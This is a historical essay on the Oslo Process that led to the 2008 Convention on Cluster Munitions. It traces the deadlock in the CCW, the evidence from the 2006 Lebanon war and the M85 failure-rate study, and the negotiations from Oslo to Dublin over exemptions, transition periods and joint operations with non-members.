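# The Oslo Process of 2007–2008 as a model for negotiating a weapons treaty outside the CCW

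## Why the CCW did not restrict cluster munitions

The Oslo Process was a series of diplomatic conferences at which governments wrote a ban on cluster munitions. Norway opened the series in February 2007, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and the treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010. Governments normally negotiated rules on such weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. The states behind the Oslo Process went elsewhere after years of trying to start a negotiation there. The CCW has since hosted talks on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Those talks also run on consensus, so the Oslo Process is an obvious model for states that want a treaty and doubt the CCW will produce one.

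*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the fullest account of the deadlock. Borrie had followed the CCW as a New Zealand diplomat and attended many of the meetings he describes. Norway's government funded the research, and Borrie sympathizes with the states that took the negotiations outside the CCW.

### What the weapon does

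A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives (submunitions, or bomblets) over an area. A pilot or gunner aims the container but not the individual submunitions. One salvo from the American Multiple Launch Rocket System can spread more than 7,200 submunitions over 200,000 square metres, and the attacker cannot steer them around any civilians in that area. This is the basis of the legal objection to the weapon at the moment of attack, because the laws of war require armed forces to distinguish between combatants and civilians.

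The military case for cluster munitions rests on their wide spread of bomblets, which compensates for moving vehicles and inaccurate bombing. A British official defended the air-dropped BL-755 on these grounds at an expert conference in Lucerne in 1974 and said its bomblets were sure to detonate on impact. The British government later put their failure rate at 5 to 7 per cent.

Submunitions that fail to explode are the other half of the problem. A common modern type trails a ribbon that arms the fuze as the bomblet falls. If the ribbon snags on a branch, or the bomblet hits the ground at an angle, it can come to rest armed, and it then takes less force to set off than most landmines. Even a low failure rate leaves many live bomblets because so many are fired at once. At a 5 per cent failure rate, that one rocket salvo would leave about 360. The problem dates back to the Second World War.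 When the German air force dropped about 1,000 bomblets on the English port of Grimsby in June 1943, 47 of the 61 deaths came after the raid.

### Consensus, and the landmine precedent

In 1974 Sweden, Norway, Mexico and four other states proposed a ban on cluster warheads with anti-personnel bomblets. The United States and several European governments criticized the proposal, and Sweden seemed to lose interest in it. When states adopted the CCW in 1980, its three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines, and incendiary weapons, but not cluster munitions.

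The CCW is a framework convention, and a state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols but can decline the rest. To add a protocol, members first agree on a mandate, which tells negotiators what to produce and by when. They usually do this at a Review Conference, held about every five years. They then negotiate the text and adopt it. By long practice, they take each step by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects. Any state can therefore block a protocol before talks begin or reject the text after years of negotiation. In 2005, after two years of work, China and Russia rejected a new protocol on anti-vehicle mines that the United States wanted.

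Defenders of the arrangement argue that the big users and producers will negotiate only in the CCW, so any rule agreed there reaches the states that matter most. Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch and was a leading campaigner against the weapon, disputes this. In *Cluster Munitions*, Goose (2008) points out that only about half the world's states belonged to the CCW, and that many of the countries with bomblets in their fields did not.

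The same two positions had already emerged over landmines. By the mid-1990s campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines. CCW members revised their landmine protocol in May 1996 but fell far short of a total ban. They banned undetectable mines but let states delay full compliance for nine years, and they kept long-lived mines legal inside marked and protected areas, with exceptions for combat. The ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate". That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to negotiate a full ban within a year, outside the CCW.

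In the Ottawa Process, a core group of mostly small and medium-sized states, including Norway, worked closely with campaigners, and 85 states met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the text. The United States attended, asked for exceptions, found little support and withdrew its proposals. The conference then adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia had stayed away. Some diplomats in Geneva afterwards attributed the treaty to the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the best-known supporter of a mine ban, and thought nobody could repeat the process.

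### Protocol V

Cluster munitions returned to the CCW's agenda after NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, in which aircraft dropped about 1,765 cluster bombs containing some 295,000 submunitions. A UN clearance centre in Kosovo kept systematic records of what its teams found and who was hurt, so critics of the weapon could argue from data for the first time. In 2000 the ICRC proposed a protocol on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded and abandoned munitions that fighting leaves behind. The protocol would also have banned the use of submunitions against military targets in populated areas and required submunitions to have self-destruct devices.

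CCW members adopted only the proposals on explosive remnants. In Protocol V, adopted on 28 November 2003, they accepted duties to clear unexploded munitions, share information to help clearance teams, and warn civilians. These provisions were voluntary for contamination that already existed. The protocol did not restrict the development or use of cluster munitions, as the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) notes. China and Pakistan had objected to the cost of more reliable designs. Russia and the United States held that states should apply the existing laws of war better before writing new ones. Two weeks before the vote, campaigners had founded the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), an alliance of non-governmental organisations. In its first statement in the CCW, the coalition complained about the lack of restrictions.

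The American and Russian argument shaped the next three years. Members filled in a questionnaire on how existing law applied to explosive remnants, and in March 2006 an Australian law professor, Timothy McCormack, reported that the law was adequate provided states implemented it. The British delegation took this as evidence that new rules were unnecessary. But McCormack had told delegates that his conclusion did not justify inaction and that he had recommended voluntary guidelines only because he thought a new protocol would be harder to achieve.

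Many governments also made a technical argument, accepting that old cluster munitions were bad but maintaining that new ones were good. Britain told the CCW in March 2005 that no more than 1 per cent of its Israeli-made M85 submunitions, which carry a self-destruct device, would fail to explode. British army tests later that year found a failure rate of 2.3 per cent. If the rate in war had been no more than 1 per cent, there would have been a respectable case for regulating cluster munitions by reliability and leaving modern stocks unrestricted.

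### Belgium and Norway

Two NATO members broke with their allies over cluster munitions before the war in Lebanon. In Belgium, staff of Handicap International, a charity that works with mine victims, helped a Socialist senator, Philippe Mahoux, redraft a bill against submunitions. Arms companies warned of job losses, and workers from one of them demonstrated against the bill. The lower house passed it on 16 February 2006 by 112 votes to 2, and Belgium became the first country to ban the weapon. Goose calls the ban comprehensive, but that spring parliament passed a second law exempting weapons that attack only armoured vehicles and cannot saturate an area. Belgian diplomats showed no wish to lead an international effort.

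Norway's parliament had asked the government in 2001 to work towards a ban on cluster munitions, but the army still held 53,000 artillery shells full of submunitions, which it called "cargo ammunition" and did not count as cluster munitions. In the autumn of 2005, a coalition of Labour, the Socialist Left and the Centre Party took office with a written promise to seek an international ban. The following spring, a television journalist and the charity Norwegian People's Aid established that many of the shells held M85 submunitions under a German name. In June 2006, the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had tested them.

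### Lebanon, July and August 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, the armed movement in southern Lebanon, fired rockets into Israel and captured two Israeli soldiers. The war that followed lasted 34 days. Both sides used cluster munitions, but on very different scales. Some of the 3,970 rockets that Hezbollah fired at Israel carried Chinese-made submunitions. Israel used artillery shells, rockets and ageing American cluster bombs. Its use was heaviest in the last three days, after the UN Security Council had agreed the ceasefire resolution on 11 August and before the firing stopped on the morning of 14 August.

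Goose, citing the UN, says there were some four million Israeli submunitions, of which as many as one million did not explode. The one million figure was an early upper estimate and would imply that a quarter failed. Borrie more cautiously writes of hundreds of thousands of unexploded submunitions. By mid-April 2007 clearance teams had destroyed more than 144,000 across more than 35 square kilometres of contaminated land, but residents and Hezbollah had carried off many others without keeping records, so there will never be an exact count.

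Tens of thousands of people drove home as soon as the fighting ended, with the harvest due. Unexploded munitions killed or injured 57 of them in the first month. By the end of September 2008, submunitions had killed 20 civilians and injured 195 since the ceasefire, and clearance accidents had killed another 14 people. Landmine Action, a British campaigning organisation, estimated the cost of lost crops, clearance, deaths and injuries at $154 million to $233 million.

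Israel maintained that cluster munitions were lawful weapons and that its forces had used them lawfully. No treaty specifically banned them, so critics had to argue from the general rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attack. A UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry did so, finding that the bombardment amounted in practice to scattering anti-personnel mines because the high failure rate was foreseeable. Borrie suggests that the gunners may have wanted to catch Hezbollah fighters as they withdrew. Until May 2009, Israel gave the UN almost no information on where it had fired the munitions, which slowed the clearance.

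The most damaging finding for the CCW was that M85 bomblets had failed to explode despite their self-destruct devices. The day after the ceasefire, UN staff found well over 100 of them in the streets around the hospital in Tibnin. At a CCW expert session that opened in Geneva in late August, many delegations did not mention the war in their statements. Then Chris Clark, who ran the UN clearance centre in southern Lebanon, showed them slides of bomblets in trees and houses at a lunchtime meeting.

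Norway held its promised tests in September. The army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets onto a prepared range in perfect conditions, and 104 bomblets failed, a rate of 1.11 per cent, just over the government's limit of 1 per cent. Ove Dullum, a physicist at the Norwegian defence research establishment, could not reconcile this rate with the reports from Lebanon and went there to investigate. He estimated a failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the same type of submunition. This undid the case for regulating by reliability, since test results were evidently a poor guide to how the weapons performed in battle.

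The participants still disagree about how much the war mattered. The American lawyer Virgil Wiebe, who took part, called it "necessary but not sufficient". The dates support his view, since Belgium's ban, the Norwegian coalition's promise and the suspension of June 2006 all came before the war. The war brought public anger and field evidence about the weapon that several European armies were defending. On 24 October Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told parliament that Norway would take the lead towards a prohibition.

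### The Third Review Conference

The CCW's Third Review Conference opened in Geneva on 7 November 2006 with a message from the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, who called for a freeze on the use of cluster munitions in populated areas. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden had already submitted a draft mandate for the CCW to negotiate a binding agreement on the harm that cluster munitions do to civilians. Norway did not co-sponsor the draft because it did not want to be bound to a CCW process.

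Sources differ on how many states eventually backed the draft. The Monitor's *How is the Convention on Cluster Munitions related to the negotiations* gives 26, Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* gives 27, and Goose gives "nearly 30". All three come from the campaigning side, and their counts probably differ because support grew during the conference. Only the number of original sponsors, six, is firm. The exact total matters little because the CCW had more than 100 members and worked by consensus, so even a large majority would not have been enough.

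Israel, Russia and the United States opposed any mandate specific to cluster munitions. Goose adds China and the United Kingdom to the states that rejected the six-nation text. These states still argued that existing law was enough, that talk of a treaty was premature, and that the weapon was legitimate and useful. Britain's position was less settled than it looked, since its development minister, Hilary Benn, had just questioned the policy in a letter to cabinet colleagues that reached the press.

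As a compromise, the European Union drafted a mandate for an expert group that would recommend "further action". The EU presented this on 15 November, and the same day Britain put forward a rival text, which it had worked out beforehand with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The British text provided for one more meeting of government experts, in 2007, to consider how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, "with particular focus on cluster munitions" and their reliability. The American delegation said it would accept the text if nobody altered it. Canada and Mexico tried to amend it but failed. Nobody really defended the EU draft, which was too weak for the six sponsors and too open-ended for their opponents. Article 36 describes the outcome as the United States blocking a negotiation with British support, while Borrie's more detailed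 account gives Britain the larger role. The accounts are compatible, since Britain wrote a text that the United States could accept.

The sponsors had a veto too. A group of interested delegations met for lunch at the New Zealand ambassador's residence in the first week and discussed withholding consensus from the whole conference unless it produced a cluster munition mandate. They eventually let the British text through, and Mexico put on record that it dissociated itself from the result. The episode points to an imbalance in the consensus practice, which favours whichever side is content with existing law because a single objection can prevent a negotiation but no number of objections can force one to begin.

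On the final day, 17 November, Sweden read out a declaration on behalf of 25 states. They called for an agreement to prohibit the use of cluster munitions among concentrations of civilians, and to prohibit and destroy those that pose serious humanitarian hazards, for example because they are unreliable or inaccurate. The declaration fell well short of the total ban that Mexico wanted because it also had to be acceptable to Germany, another of the 25 states.

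The day before the closing session, Støre announced in Oslo that Norway would host a conference to start work on a ban. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian official in charge of the project and a veteran of the Ottawa Process, repeated the announcement at the session, and the campaigners in the room applauded. The head of the American delegation, Ronald Bettauer, said that Washington was "disappointed" and that going outside the framework was "not healthy for the CCW". The British ambassador, John Duncan, later recalled being "very annoyed", because his team had assembled a coalition in under five days on a subject that had been stalled for years, and Norway had undercut it. His complaint was partly fair, since Norway had decided to lead a ban effort before the conference opened, but his coalition had agreed only to another discussion, with no negotiation in prospect. Norway used the 25 names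 on the Swedish declaration as its first list of governments to invite.

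## How the Oslo Process worked, from Oslo to Wellington

### The Oslo Declaration

Norway hoped for about 30 governments at the conference in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 came. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away from this conference and the later ones. The Norwegians particularly wanted Britain to attend. According to Borrie, Støre reasoned that the project would be harder to call anti-NATO if the British were there. The purpose of the conference was to create a track parallel to the CCW, but Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted the invitation in a letter saying that Britain did not want to create a parallel track. She underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink.

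Delegates had a day and a half to agree on a declaration, which Kongstad and a Mexican colleague had kept short. Governments that endorsed it promised to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for survivor care, clearance and stockpile destruction. The declaration also named the next meetings, in Lima, Vienna and Dublin.

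"Unacceptable harm" could describe only the worst cluster munitions, leaving the rest legal, or the whole class. Støre's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause such harm, and several European delegations noticed that the draft declaration dropped the word. Germany wanted a definition in the text, but Kongstad resisted nearly all changes and argued that later meetings would settle the matter. The ambiguity meant that Britain, which planned to give up only what it called "dumb" cluster munitions, such as those without a self-destruct device, could sign alongside Ireland and Mexico, which wanted to outlaw them all. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Effort Moving Ahead*, Norway also added a line about continuing the work "in all relevant fora", so that nobody had to renounce the CCW, and Britain thanked Norway for it.

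On the last morning of the Oslo conference, delegates from NATO countries were still telephoning their capitals. Canada announced its support first, and 46 of the 49 governments endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France and Germany. Japan, Poland and Romania declined, saying they preferred the CCW. Endorsing the declaration carried little risk at this stage, since it had no legal force and several signatories, including Sweden and Germany, called its deadline an ambition. But these governments had now publicly promised a treaty, which no CCW mandate on cluster munitions had required of them.

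### The core group and the campaigners

Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland had helped Norway before the conference but gradually withdrew afterwards, and the core group settled at seven members. They disagreed about what to ban. Norway thought that some weapons with sensor-guided submunitions should stay legal, while Austria moved towards banning nearly everything. But they agreed on how to run the process and shared the work of chairing sessions, lobbying other governments and preparing the drafts.

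The Cluster Munition Coalition had to expand quickly. It had grown out of a meeting of landmine campaigners in Ireland in April 2003, and in mid-2006 it still had only one full-time employee, its coordinator Thomas Nash. In January 2007 its steering committee chose standing co-chairs: Goose, Simon Conway of Landmine Action and, shortly afterwards, Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lent the coalition its network and hired a campaigner with Norwegian government money. By the Oslo conference the coalition had 177 member organisations.

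The committee members argued about what to demand. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, which they thought more governments would support. Nash and Landmine Action feared that sorting the weapons into good and bad types would repeat the CCW's discussions. In January they compromised by calling for a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm", the phrase that 46 governments then adopted in Oslo. That spring the coalition changed its demand to a treaty "banning cluster munitions", which usefully made the Oslo Declaration look like the middle ground.

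In the CCW, campaigners had sat at the back of the room and spoken at the end of sessions. In the Oslo Process they had seats in the hall and could join the informal consultations, where a few specialists among them questioned governments about the exemptions they wanted. Other campaigners lobbied delegates from their own regions and kept up pressure at home between conferences.

### Lima, Belgrade and Vienna

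At the Lima conference, from 23 to 25 May 2007, states discussed a text that the core group had modelled largely on the Mine Ban Treaty. Peru's agenda put help for victims, clearance and stockpiles first and left the definition of a cluster munition to the last day. France, supported by Britain and Germany among others, wanted to start with the definition. Austria persuaded them to accept discussing it on the second afternoon. Borrie counts 68 states in Lima, while The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* counts 67, of which 27 were new to the process. Many of the newcomers were from Africa, Asia and Latin America and cared more about the weapons' effects on civilians than about their military uses.

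The core group set out to recruit more governments. In September 2007 Norway invited many of them to Oslo to mark ten years of the Mine Ban Treaty and used the occasion to win their support. On 3 and 4 October, Serbia and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held a conference in Belgrade for countries affected by cluster munitions. Of the 37 governments that attended, 22 were from affected countries, and many of these did not belong to the CCW. UNDP helped developing countries take part throughout the process, although the core group paid most of the cost of running it.

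Survivors also spoke in Belgrade, including Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American submunition in 2000. Handicap International organised him and others into a group called the Ban Advocates. Some campaigners worried about exploiting the survivors, and the organisers gave them a say in their role. Some diplomats later complained privately of "emotional blackmail".

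The Vienna conference, from 5 to 7 December, drew 138 states, more than 50 of them African. The CCW had 104 members. Most delegations now saw no reason to exempt any cluster munition, and some like-minded states objected that countries without the weapon were deciding the fate of other countries' arsenals. This objection had some merit, since a country without cluster munitions gives up nothing by banning them. But several of the most vocal delegations, such as Lebanon's, came from countries where submunitions had fallen.

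### The CCW's rival mandate

The United States had meanwhile changed its position in Geneva. In June 2007 it announced that it would support CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, though not a ban, and that it had "taken no position" on their outcome. In November the CCW's members agreed by consensus to "negotiate a proposal" on the weapon's humanitarian impact, while balancing military and humanitarian considerations, and set aside up to seven weeks for this in 2008. They had resisted any such step for more than 25 years, and Borrie credits the change to the Oslo Process. The like-minded states wanted the mandate because it kept the United States in negotiations and gave them an alternative forum if the Oslo treaty became too strict.

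Attendance in Vienna a few weeks later showed that the CCW mandate had not drawn states away from the Oslo Process. Governments could work in both places, and most CCW members were already doing so. The mandate was also weak, since it provided for a proposal rather than a treaty. Russia told the November meeting that it was not sure there was a basis for negotiation, and it rejected both new restrictions and technical standards. China also opposed technical standards. Because the CCW worked by consensus, either country could block even the modest reliability rule that some like-minded states hoped for.

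The CCW talks in 2008 bore this out. In April the American delegation asked for time to finish reviewing its policy. In July, two months after the Oslo Process produced its treaty, CCW members still disagreed about whether they needed new rules. Disarmament Insight (2008), a blog to which Borrie contributed, quoted someone in the room as saying "the treadmill is turning, but the hamster is dead", though Borrie thought the talks might still achieve something.

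### Two ways to draft a definition

Diplomats usually negotiate by collecting everyone's wording in one text, with square brackets around whatever is in dispute. The CCW did this in January 2008. Russia had complained that nobody had defined a cluster munition, so the Danish chair asked the Russians to lead the drafting. According to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008), they produced a single page with 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible permutations. Borrie's later book gives the number of brackets as 20 sets, presumably pairs. A disputed phrase could stay in such a text for as long as its sponsor wanted.

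The core group kept control of the draft and revised it between conferences based on its own judgement of where opinion lay, rather than putting disputed wording in brackets. The Lima draft had a broad definition but excluded weapons whose submunitions detect and engage individual targets. For Vienna, the core group dropped "unacceptable harm" from the main prohibition and defined a cluster munition as anything designed to release explosive submunitions. It then added the words "It does not mean the following" and three blank lines. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording for one of the blanks and persuade everyone else to accept it.

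Nash had lobbied the core group for this approach in October, arguing that there was no evidence for a distinction between good and bad cluster munitions. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, had the more practical reason that asking what to include and exclude gave the discussion a structure. In Vienna delegates filled two of the blanks with munitions that release flares, smoke, chaff or electronic effects, which few people minded, and left the third open.

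The like-minded states argued for exempting accurate and reliable cluster munitions. France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain pointed out that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, and inferred that accurate and reliable ones were acceptable. The ICRC delegation replied that the phrase described virtually every cluster munition used to date and was not a test for exemptions.

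### The M85 study

The M85, which had a self-destruct device, was the best candidate for a reliable cluster munition. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), presented at Vienna, examined how the weapon had performed in Lebanon. Colin King had been a bomb disposal officer in the British army. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work and Østern co-chaired the coalition, so the study came from one side of the argument. But the M85 was the only self-destructing bomblet with a documented combat record, and its defenders had no comparable field data.

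The team surveyed strike sites in southern Lebanon as clearance workers cleared them, examined the unexploded bomblets, or duds, and compared the results with Norway's firing tests. The failure rate was 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three sites with enough data for a firm figure, whereas manufacturers and several governments put it below 1 per cent. The team's figures were conservative because they excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly.

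One type of artillery shell that delivers M85 bomblets holds 49 of them, according to Human Rights Watch. If a battery fired 20 of these shells at one target, it would deliver 980 bomblets. A failure rate of 1 per cent would leave about 10 duds, while the rates from Lebanon would leave between 94 and 120.

King and colleagues also explained why the backup self-destruct device had not helped. The M85 arms by spinning, and a shell fired with a stronger charge spins faster, sometimes fast enough to break parts of the fuze. Other bomblets are crushed as they leave the shell, or lose their ribbon. Such damage can stop a bomblet from arming, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device can work. Tests rarely reveal the problem because test ranges have hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct device is seldom needed.

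Some manufacturers quoted a lower number, the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only armed duds. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7 per cent but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 per cent. King and colleagues rejected the distinction because rough handling can arm an unarmed dud and then set it off.

Evidence from three sites and one army's stockpile cannot establish the M85's failure rate everywhere. The bomblet failed less often than the older American types, although the team could not tell how much of this was due to the self-destruct device. But a treaty exemption would have depended on the claim that fewer than 1 per cent failed in war, and the evidence was strong enough to refute it. Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland still defended self-destruct devices at the next conference but persuaded few delegations.

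### What the like-minded states wanted

The Monitor lists 14 states in the like-minded group: Australia, Canada, Japan and 11 European states (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic). The exemptions they wanted differed because each state tended to defend the weapons it owned or hoped to buy. Many also asked for a transition period in which they could keep using banned weapons until they had replacements. Their opponents thought it absurd to declare a weapon's harm unacceptable and then allow its use for some years, and said states that needed time could join later.

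The other demand was for interoperability. The draft prohibited assisting anyone with a banned activity, and Australia argued in a paper with 11 co-sponsors that this could expose soldiers serving alongside Americans to prosecution. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, an officer could leave the room when allies planned to use mines. Australia argued that cluster munitions were so much more common that an officer in a joint headquarters could not keep leaving, and that troops calling for air support might not know what the aircraft would drop. The United States had sent its NATO allies a paper with nearly the same arguments. Norway, a NATO member, answered that allies bound by different treaties already worked together and solved such problems in practice.

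### Wellington

The Wellington conference, from 18 to 22 February 2008, was the last before the treaty negotiations in Dublin. Reported attendance ranges from 103 countries in *More than 80 countries sign up*, a statement by New Zealand's disarmament minister (Goff 2008), to 124 in Borrie's article. The core group had renamed its text the "draft Cluster Munitions Convention", and the like-minded states arrived determined to change it before it went to Dublin.

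MacKay, now chairing the whole conference, let them explain their proposals at length but refused to negotiate the text. The British responded with a deliberate show of crisis, which they called "shock and recover". On Wednesday, Australian, British, Danish and German delegates clashed with the core group at a private meeting, and MacKay took much of the criticism. The pressure also led to a backlash on Thursday, when a delegation led by Lebanon, speaking for around 30 developing and affected countries, asked MacKay not to change the key provisions.

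By then any revision would have looked like a victory for one side. MacKay later told Borrie that he could have given the like-minded states something, such as a placeholder on interoperability and some general wording in the third blank. Instead the core group left the draft as it was and put the amendments proposed by 20 countries into a separate compendium. Austria and Ireland had to submit improvements on victim assistance and clearance as national proposals, even though the talks on both subjects had gone well.

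The status of the compendium mattered because of the draft rules for the Dublin conference, which called for general agreement but allowed votes if that failed. The core group's draft would be the "basic proposal", and according to the Monitor, changing it would take a two-thirds majority of the participating governments. Borrie treats this as one interpretation of the rules. If the Monitor is right, an amendment would have needed the votes of 72 of the 107 states that eventually took full part in Dublin. The like-minded group had 14 states, any one of which could have blocked the whole text in the CCW.

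Some of the like-minded states argued that nobody had agreed to the draft, so their amendments deserved equal standing. MacKay replied that the draft came from several rounds of open talks, while many of the amendments were minority views. Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the Irish ambassador due to preside in Dublin, assured them that the difference in standing would not matter in practice and that the text would belong to the conference. The complaint was fair about the drafting, because the core group alone had decided what went into the text. But the like-minded states had argued their case at every conference, and their main difficulty was that most other states disagreed with them.

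They also complained about the campaigners, who applauded speeches they liked and stood outside with placards shaming individual countries. Canada's chief delegate, Earl Turcotte, said in closing that the countries under attack would be among the new treaty's strongest supporters. The coalition itself was divided over the placards. Some veterans of the landmine campaign thought it had become too friendly with governments, while its negotiators were trying to win over the same delegates their colleagues were picketing. After the conference, some like-minded states asked Ireland to keep campaigners out of the informal talks in Dublin.

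The like-minded states stayed in the process because only governments that subscribed to the Wellington Declaration could take full part in Dublin, while the others could only observe. The declaration sent the core group's draft forward as the basic proposal, with the compendium attached, and kept the phrase "unacceptable harm". On the final day, 82 states adopted it. The list published with the Wellington Conference on Cluster Munitions (2008) declaration includes all 14 like-minded states, including Japan, which had refused to endorse the Oslo Declaration a year earlier. Britain said it still could not support the whole draft.

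More governments subscribed over the next three months, as regional meetings in Zambia, Mexico and Thailand built support. The total had reached 111 before the Dublin conference opened on 19 May, and 119 by 23 May, the end of its first week.

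## The Dublin agreement and the treaty's record

The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008 at Croke Park, a Gaelic football stadium. The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, had spent much of his career on the Northern Ireland peace process and was new to arms control. He told delegates that he hoped for consensus, but that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week. The conference had eight or nine working days, partly because Céline Dion was due to sing at the stadium on the evening of 30 May.

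Delegates agreed fairly easily on most of the treaty, including help for victims and deadlines of eight years for destroying stockpiles and ten for clearing land. They had more trouble with exemptions, a transition period and joint operations with the United States, which had been left unresolved at Wellington.

### Exemptions and delays

O'Ceallaigh left the definition to Don MacKay, who had run the discussions on it in Vienna and Wellington. MacKay held open meetings where the Red Cross, the UN and campaigners could speak, and he made each government that wanted an exemption explain what its weapon would do to civilians. He often asked Colin King, co-author of the M85 study, for a technical opinion. Many developing and affected countries wanted no exemptions at all, and the core group nicknamed them the "teetotallers". MacKay told them they could examine what an exemption might look like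 without accepting that there should be one.

By the first Thursday he had a text for the last blank in the draft. In its final form, as Article 2(2)(c), it exempts a munition only if it passes all of these tests:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
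- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inert if it fails to explode.

The M85 fails every test. The shells that carry it hold far more than nine bomblets, and each bomblet weighs a few hundred grams and cannot detect a target. It has a self-destruct device, but the device is not electronic.

The M73 comes slightly closer. British Apache helicopters fired it from rockets that carried nine submunitions each, so it passes the test on numbers. But it is too light and lacks a sensor and the electronic safeguards. Some delegations wanted an exemption for "direct fire" weapons like the M73, which the crew aims straight at the target.

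The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, meets the treaty's standard. It releases two submunitions that search the ground for vehicles and destroy themselves if they find none. *Will Oslo be the Next Ottawa?* (Abramson, 2008) reports that, according to most experts, no cluster munition used in combat by then would have met the standard.

The limits also reflected what European armies owned. Norway proposed minimum and maximum weights, with the campaigners' support. France wanted the upper limit, which became 20 kilograms, because it excluded the heavy submunitions of its APACHE runway-attack missile from the definition. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also targets individual vehicles, and its manufacturer, Textron, had sent representatives to argue that it avoided the usual dangers. The treaty bans it because its submunitions are too numerous and too light. A limit on numbers makes humanitarian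 sense, but the chosen figures were convenient for governments taking part in the negotiations.

The Cluster Munition Coalition's negotiators thought this was more than they could have hoped for. Many of the coalition's campaigners were furious, since the banner in their headquarters read "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes". Richard Moyes, who handled the definition for the coalition, and Thomas Nash spent a morning listening to their criticism.

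The campaigners did get their way on transition periods, which Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had proposed for banned weapons. On Friday 23 May, Switzerland suggested postponing the discussion until the definition was clearer. Mexico asked delegations to give their views immediately, and nearly 60 opposed a transition period of any kind. Venezuela said there was no point in further talks when 80 per cent of the conference was against the idea, and diplomats applauded. Germany's consultations with other governments over the weekend did not change the outcome. A transition period had also become less urgent, because the definition allowed sensor-guided shells that could partly replace the banned weapons.

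### Article 21

Norway wanted to run the talks on interoperability, but several like-minded states distrusted Norway, so O'Ceallaigh chose a Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener. She limited the discussions to fewer than 20 delegations. On 21 May Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, told reporters in Washington that the draft would keep American warships out of disaster relief because most American units had cluster munitions in their inventory. Borrie reports that even officials from other NATO countries found this claim puzzling. The like-minded states were more worried that their soldiers could be prosecuted.

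Article 21 gives those soldiers broad protection by allowing them to take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Their governments still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon, or expressly request its use when the choice of munitions is within their "exclusive control". Members must also encourage other states to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. A British officer could therefore stay in a headquarters that planned an American cluster strike, and British troops could call for American air support. The officer could not ask for cluster bombs if Britain alone controlled the choice of munitions, though Britain seldom would have sole control in a joint headquarters.

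American bases were harder to deal with. France had none, and Germany had no legal jurisdiction over those on its soil. Britain was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the United States probably kept cluster munitions at many of them. The British wanted a clause allowing members to "host" states that engaged in banned activities. Many delegations thought this would let members evade the whole treaty. On the evening of Tuesday 27 May, Britain accepted a version that did not mention hosting. The treaty therefore does not clearly allow or forbid foreign stocks on a member's territory. Abramson reported that British officials planned to ask the United States to remove its stocks within eight years, while some other governments saw no basis for such a request.

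The coalition objected to Article 21 because it allows joint operations with non-members notwithstanding Article 1, which forbids members to assist anyone with a banned activity. If a member's tanker refuels an American aircraft loaded with cluster bombs, lawyers can argue either way about whether the member has broken the treaty. The coalition called the article the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". The complaint was justified, but several of the like-minded states would not have joined without an article like it.

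### The last two days

On that Tuesday afternoon O'Ceallaigh took the draft back from his helpers and began meeting delegations one by one. The Irish knew by then that they could get a treaty without Britain, but they wanted Britain in because other American allies with stockpiles of cluster munitions would find it harder to join without it.

The British government was under pressure at home. Nine retired senior commanders had urged it in *The Times* to give up its remaining cluster munitions, and nearly 80 per cent of respondents in a poll for campaigners supported a ban. The governing Labour Party had also just lost a by-election in a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. On Tuesday night the *Guardian* reported that ministers had overruled the military and would scrap the whole arsenal. The British delegation had fought hard for the M73 until Prime Minister Gordon Brown confirmed on Wednesday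 that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

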